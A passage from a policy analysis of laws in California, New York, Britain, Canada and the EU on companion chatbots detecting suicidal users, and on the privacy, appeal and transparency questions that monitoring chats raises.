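Two American states now require companion chatbots to respond to signs of suicide, and Canada is considering a stricter rule. European law restricts how providers may look for those signs.

### Duties to notice suicidal users

California's SB 243 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Law on Companion Chatbots (SB 243) enters into force with grace period*. The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025) requires operators to have a protocol for preventing a companion chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm before they can offer it. If a user expresses suicidal thoughts, the chatbot must refer them to a crisis service. The definition covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations, so it may well include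 general assistants such as ChatGPT.

A filter inside the chat can check the message and show the notice without keeping any of the text. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many crisis notices they issued in the previous calendar year. The report may not contain personal information, so operators need to keep only a count. The first reports will presumably cover 2026, so operators should have been counting since January.

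The number of notices won't show much about users, because a provider that lowers its classifier's threshold will report more notices even if its users are no more troubled than before. One person who sees the notice 50 times also adds as much to the count as 50 people who see it once. An earlier version of the bill would have required regular audits by outsiders, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. Amendments replaced the audits with self-reporting, and the bill lost some of its support, according to a later analysis by the California Legislature.

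Anyone harmed by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. A provider may therefore have to prove that it showed the notice to a particular person, which gives it a reason to keep more than a count of notices shown. It could log the date and the notice without saving the chat.

New York's law has applied since 5 November 2025, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day (Mitrani, *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*). The main duty, in the New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025), is to make "reasonable efforts" to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer the user to a crisis service. A filter can do this too, and the section doesn't require records or reports. Mondaq's *California and New York launch AI companion safety laws* notes that the law doesn't define an "expression"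 of self-harm or say which efforts are reasonable, apart from the referral.

Providers risk a penalty for missing a suicidal user but not for showing a helpline number to a novelist writing about suicide, so they will probably set a low threshold for flagging chats. This does little harm unless they also use the flags to send chats to reviewers.

### Britain and Canada

The British Parliament designed the Online Safety Act 2023 mainly for social media and search engines. The Act covers a chatbot if users can share its output or their own characters with each other, or if it searches the web. It generally doesn't cover a companion chatbot that only talks to one person at a time.

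On 8 December 2026 the government opened a seven-week consultation on closing this gap. *UK moves to bring standalone AI chatbots under Online Safety Act* (The News International, 2026) reports that Ofcom, the regulator, would enforce the Act's rules on illegal content across conversational AI, media generators and coding tools. Encouraging suicide is a crime in Britain, so the rules would apply to a companion character that urged a user to die, but not to a user who only said they wanted to die.

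A filter on replies could therefore probably meet most of the requirements the Act would place on the chat itself. Services under the Act must also assess their risks in writing, keep records of their safety measures and let users complain, but they can do this without storing everyone's conversations. Ofcom's codes of practice are not allowed to recommend software that scans users' private communications. Parliament will have to decide whether chatbot conversations should have the same protection.

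Canada's government introduced the Safe Social Media Act on 10 June 2026, four months after the Tumbler Ridge attack. Under the House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), a chatbot must "immediately interrupt its interaction" if a user expresses suicidal thoughts or an intention to kill or seriously injure someone. It must then direct the user to a crisis service that is currently open and lets them talk to a person.

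The bill goes further than the laws in California and New York, which let the chatbot show a notice and continue the conversation. Someone who mentions a passing thought of suicide and is cut off may not mention it again. The bill doesn't specify how long the interruption must last, so a provider might be able to give the referral and then resume the chat, which would be kinder.

The bill doesn't require operators to search proactively for "harmful content", but its definition of that term doesn't include an adult's own suicidal thoughts. Software also has to check a user's words before a chatbot can interrupt a conversation because of them. In practice, providers would therefore have to scan every message, though they could use a filter that stores nothing.

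Operators would also have to keep the records needed to check their compliance and submit a safety plan to a new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission. The plan would have to include any criteria the operator uses for notifying the police, the number of notifications and the agencies that received them. Operators would have to publish the plan, leaving out the circumstances of each notification and anything else about it that could prejudice an investigation.

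The Commission would have to issue guidelines on when operators should notify the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. The bill's test is "reasonable grounds to suspect" a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person. The test doesn't mention imminence, so it might have covered the Tumbler Ridge account in June 2025. It might also cover many harmless people, because suspicion of a risk is a low standard. The bill doesn't require these reports, but an operator that ignored the guidelines would find that hard to defend after an attack.

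Canada's Bill C-34 would protect free expression less for chatbot users than for social media users. Under the bill, social media companies don't have to adopt measures that unreasonably limit expression, but the part on chatbots has no such clause. DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026) gives the maximum administrative penalty as C$10 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. A chatbot provider facing that penalty may well choose to block too much fiction rather than too little.

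The bill may still change. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) reported on 5 December that the parliamentary committee had one day of public testimony left and would consider amendments in the new year. Geist (2026), in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, criticises the government for leaving dozens of key issues to later regulations, including how many users a chatbot must have before the duties apply. DLA Piper expects it could take years for all the provisions to come into force.

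| Law | Status in December 2026 | Could a filter do what it requires in the chat? | Records or reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243 | In force | Yes | A yearly count of crisis notices from July 2027 |
| New York's companion law | In force | Yes | None in the section on self-harm |
| UK Online Safety Act | Doesn't cover most one-to-one chatbots; consultation open | Probably | Risk assessments and records of safety measures |
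| Canada's Bill C-34 | In committee | Yes, with a crisis service that is open | Compliance records and a published safety plan |

None of these laws requires a provider's staff to read a suicidal adult's chat, so a provider that has them read it does so by choice.

### What European law restricts

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a provider to have a legal ground for everything it does with a user's words, even if its software only scans them and deletes them a moment later. For safety scans, a provider will often rely on its "legitimate interests". It must then show that the scan is necessary and that the user's interests don't outweigh its own. The scan isn't necessary if something less intrusive would work about as well.

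Stricter rules apply to information about health, sex life, religion or political opinions. A provider may use it only under a specific exception, such as the user's explicit consent. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that this protection doesn't depend on whether the information is correct. So if a classifier wrongly labels a novelist suicidal, the label is still sensitive data.

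The GDPR also restricts decisions that software makes alone if they have legal or similarly serious effects. Permanently closing the account of someone who has confided in the same companion chatbot for two years may well have such an effect, though showing someone a helpline number probably does not.

Italy's data-protection authority has applied the GDPR to Luka, the company behind Replika. In February 2023 the authority ordered Luka to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and emotionally fragile people. In April 2025 it fined the company €5 million. It found that when it issued the 2023 order, Luka had not identified a legal ground for its processing, had an inadequate privacy policy and had no way of checking users' ages. It also opened a separate inquiry into how Luka trained its model.

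The finding on legal grounds matters for monitoring, even though neither decision was about employees reading chats for safety, because a user who agrees to chat with a companion chatbot hasn't agreed to everything the company might do with the conversation. A provider should be able to name separate legal grounds for replying, training and safety scans, and tell users which ground applies to each.

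### A late-night chat, step by step

Suppose a woman in Lyon tells a chatbot that she doesn't want to be alive by the weekend. A classifier scans the message and flags it, and an employee reads the chat. The table shows the main rules for each step and for what might follow. The articles are from the GDPR, except where the table names the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online services.

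| Step | Main rules | What the provider needs |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot replies | Articles 6 and 9 | A legal ground for replying, and an exception for details about her health |
| A classifier scans the message | Articles 5, 6, 9 and 35 | Proof that the scan is necessary, an exception for health data, and usually an assessment of the risks |
| The provider stores the flag | Articles 5 and 9 | A reason for keeping it, and a date for deleting it |
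| An employee or contractor reads the chat | Articles 5, 6, 9, 28 and 32, and Chapter V if the text leaves Europe | Proof that reading is necessary, tight limits on access, and a contract with any outside firm |
| The provider restricts her account | Article 22 if software decides alone; DSA Articles 17 and 20 where they apply | Reasons for the decision, and a way to have a person reconsider it |
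| The provider calls an ambulance | Articles 6 and 9 | Evidence that her life is in danger and that she can't consent |
| She asks what happened | Article 15 | A copy of her data, and an account of how the provider used it |

Under the GDPR, it is easier to justify calling an ambulance for a user than scanning everyone's messages to find that user. The law allows a provider to use health data to save someone's life if that person is physically or legally unable to consent. This may apply to a user who describes a suicide attempt and then stops answering, but it is much less likely to apply to someone who is still typing and could be asked for consent. It doesn't apply to the millions of other people whose messages the classifier also scans.

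The provider could ask for explicit consent instead. It would have to ask separately from its terms of service and let users refuse, and some of those most at risk probably would. A country could also pass a law that permits such scans in the public interest. Britain's Data Protection Act 2018 already lets organisations, in limited circumstances, use health data without consent to protect some adults at risk. A European law could allow the scan but forbid the provider to keep the result.

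The provider will find it even harder to show that an employee needs to read the chat. If the chatbot can reply with care, offer a helpline and ask whether to message her sister, the provider has to explain what a reviewer would add. Being able to call an ambulance would be an important addition, but only confirming that the flag was correct doesn't help her.

Human review doesn't always avoid the restriction on automated decisions. In its *SCHUFA* ruling (2023), the Court of Justice treated a credit score as an automated decision when lenders relied heavily on it. If reviewers spend ten seconds on each chat and confirm nearly every flag, a regulator could treat the classifier's score the same way.

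A chatbot user may later be able to find out that someone read her chat. In *Pankki S* (2023), a case about a Finnish bank, the Court of Justice held that a customer could learn when and why staff had looked at his data, though generally not which employees had done so. The same reasoning should apply to a chatbot provider's access logs. But the user has to ask, and most users probably won't think to do so.

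### American wiretapping claims and the model bill

American wiretapping law protects users better against outsiders than against the provider. The federal Wiretap Act forbids companies to intercept other people's communications, but generally allows interception if one party to the conversation consents. A chatbot's provider can argue that it is a party. California's Invasion of Privacy Act requires everyone's consent and allows damages of $5,000 per violation, but it also exempts the parties to a conversation.

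Users' legal claims have a better chance when a second company supplies the technology. In *Ambriz v. Google* (2025), people who had phoned the customer service lines of companies such as Verizon alleged that Google had used AI to eavesdrop on their calls. A federal judge in California let the case continue, partly because Google was allegedly able to use the calls to improve its own models. Other judges have asked whether the supplier actually used the data for itself. Under either test, a company that supplies a model to a companion app could face a claim if it trained on the app's chats without users' consent. The trackers that sent chat text to Meta and Microsoft raise a similar problem, because users weren't talking to either company.

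The Tumbler Ridge ruling left open the possibility that courts will treat the provider as the recipient of every message. If they do, users could lose protection under the Wiretap Act as well as the Stored Communications Act, and would depend more on new legislation.

In early 2026 the Consumer Federation of America published the People-First Chatbot Bill, a model text for legislators that dozens of civil-society groups have endorsed. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* lists the privacy questions the bill raises, including the use of personal data for purposes beyond the conversation, users' access to their own chat logs, and advertising based on what a chatbot infers about someone. The bill also covers selling or sharing chat logs, including with governments, and classifying a user's personality or behaviour when the user hasn't expressly asked for it.

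Rules on classification could conflict with the suicide laws, because a suicide-risk score arguably classifies a user's behaviour without the user asking for it. A state that adopted both would need an exception for crisis detection, preferably one that let software check a message but not build a profile of the user.

Zweifel-Keegan also warns that a law covering only "inputs" and "outputs" may miss much of the data. A chatbot's system can also contain memories, inferences about the user and hidden reasoning, and the user might not see any of it. Safety scores are another example. Dozens of state bills deal with chatbot safety, but few include privacy rules, so legislators may require detection long before they limit what providers do with the results.

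### What users are told

Google puts its warning about human reviewers inside Gemini and asks users not to enter anything confidential, while OpenAI's notice is on a help page.

Google's approach is better because people see the warning where they type. But it leaves users to protect themselves by not confiding in the chatbot, which is hard when the product encourages them to confide. The warning also doesn't distinguish between reviews that improve the chatbot and reviews that could lead to a call to the police.

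Neither California's law nor Canada's bill expressly requires a provider to tell users that an employee may read what they write. California requires operators to publish details of their suicide protocol and to tell users that they are talking to a machine if they could reasonably think otherwise. Canada's bill would require public guidelines on how a chatbot handles a crisis. The EU's GDPR comes closer to requiring that disclosure, because a provider must explain why it uses personal data, its legal grounds for doing so and who receives the data. Companies usually do this in a privacy policy, which few people read.

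A useful notice could be as short as "Software checks your chats for threats to other people. If it finds one, an employee may read the chat and call the police." A second screen could explain what happens to chats about suicide, how long the provider keeps flagged text and how to appeal. The notice might make some people more guarded, but they would have good reason to be, and the provider shouldn't gain their trust by withholding this information.

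### Appeals and published figures

The EU's Digital Services Act gives users of online platforms the right to be told why a company has restricted them and to file a complaint that software can't decide alone. If the complaint fails, they can go to an independent dispute body. It isn't settled how far these rights extend to private chats with a chatbot. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* covers ChatGPT but limits complaints to "certain moderation decisions".

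Under Canada's bill, if a social media company removes a post as child abuse material or as an intimate image shared without consent, the person who posted it could argue against the removal and ask for reconsideration. Chatbot users could report the chatbot's failures, but the bill gives them no right to challenge being banned or reported to the police.

The DSA requires companies to publish figures on their moderation, including error rates for automated tools and the outcomes of complaints. OpenAI puts its figures for 2025 in separate spreadsheets, and the cover letter gives no totals for automated decisions, errors or appeals. According to the letter, OpenAI received no orders under the DSA from EU governments to remove illegal content or provide information.

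The letter also explains some counting rules that could mislead readers of the spreadsheets. OpenAI counts a warning to a user as a suspension. If it removes one item and closes the account, it counts two actions. For some categories, it reports the median of the subcategories' median response times, regardless of how many cases each contains. If three subcategories had medians of 1, 2 and 100 hours, OpenAI would report 2 hours for the category, even if almost every case was in the slowest one.

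Even perfect figures of this kind would leave out much of the privacy that users lose. The DSA requires companies to count the actions they take on their own initiative, but if software flags a chat and an employee reads it and dismisses the flag, the company has no action to count.

A low number of successful appeals wouldn't prove that a provider makes few mistakes, either. In the earlier example, the provider banned about 770 dangerous users and 200 harmless ones after human review. Suppose that half of the harmless users and a tenth of the dangerous ones appeal, and that the provider decides every appeal correctly. It would reverse the ban in 100 of 177 appeals, or 56%, but those reversals would make up only 10% of all its bans. Neither figure matches the true share of wrongful bans, which is 21%.

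OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months, which may tell users more. The first will cover July to December 2026. According to Rijo, it will explain how OpenAI trains its systems to detect and investigate violence and other safety problems, and will describe new safeguards and policy changes. OpenAI promises "meaningful findings" and can decide for itself which findings count, but it hasn't committed to publishing how many accounts it bans or how many chats it ends automatically.

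In testimony to a US House subcommittee, King (2025) recommended requiring chatbot developers to track and report measures of privacy, safety and harm, and to give vetted researchers more access to training data. Canada's bill would let accredited researchers request some of the data behind a provider's safety plan, but not the chats.

To judge a monitoring system, an outsider would need at least the five figures in this table, separately for each kind of harm. The second column continues the invented example of a search for violent threats.

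| Figure | Example | What it helps to show |
|---|---|---|
| Chats scanned | 1 billion | How many conversations the software checks |
| Chats flagged | About 1 million | How often the first check raises an alarm |
| Chats read by a person | About 10,800 | How many users lose privacy to a stranger |
| Chats acted on, by type of action | About 970 bans | How often reading a chat leads to a consequence |
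| Actions reversed on appeal | 100 | The minimum number of mistakes |
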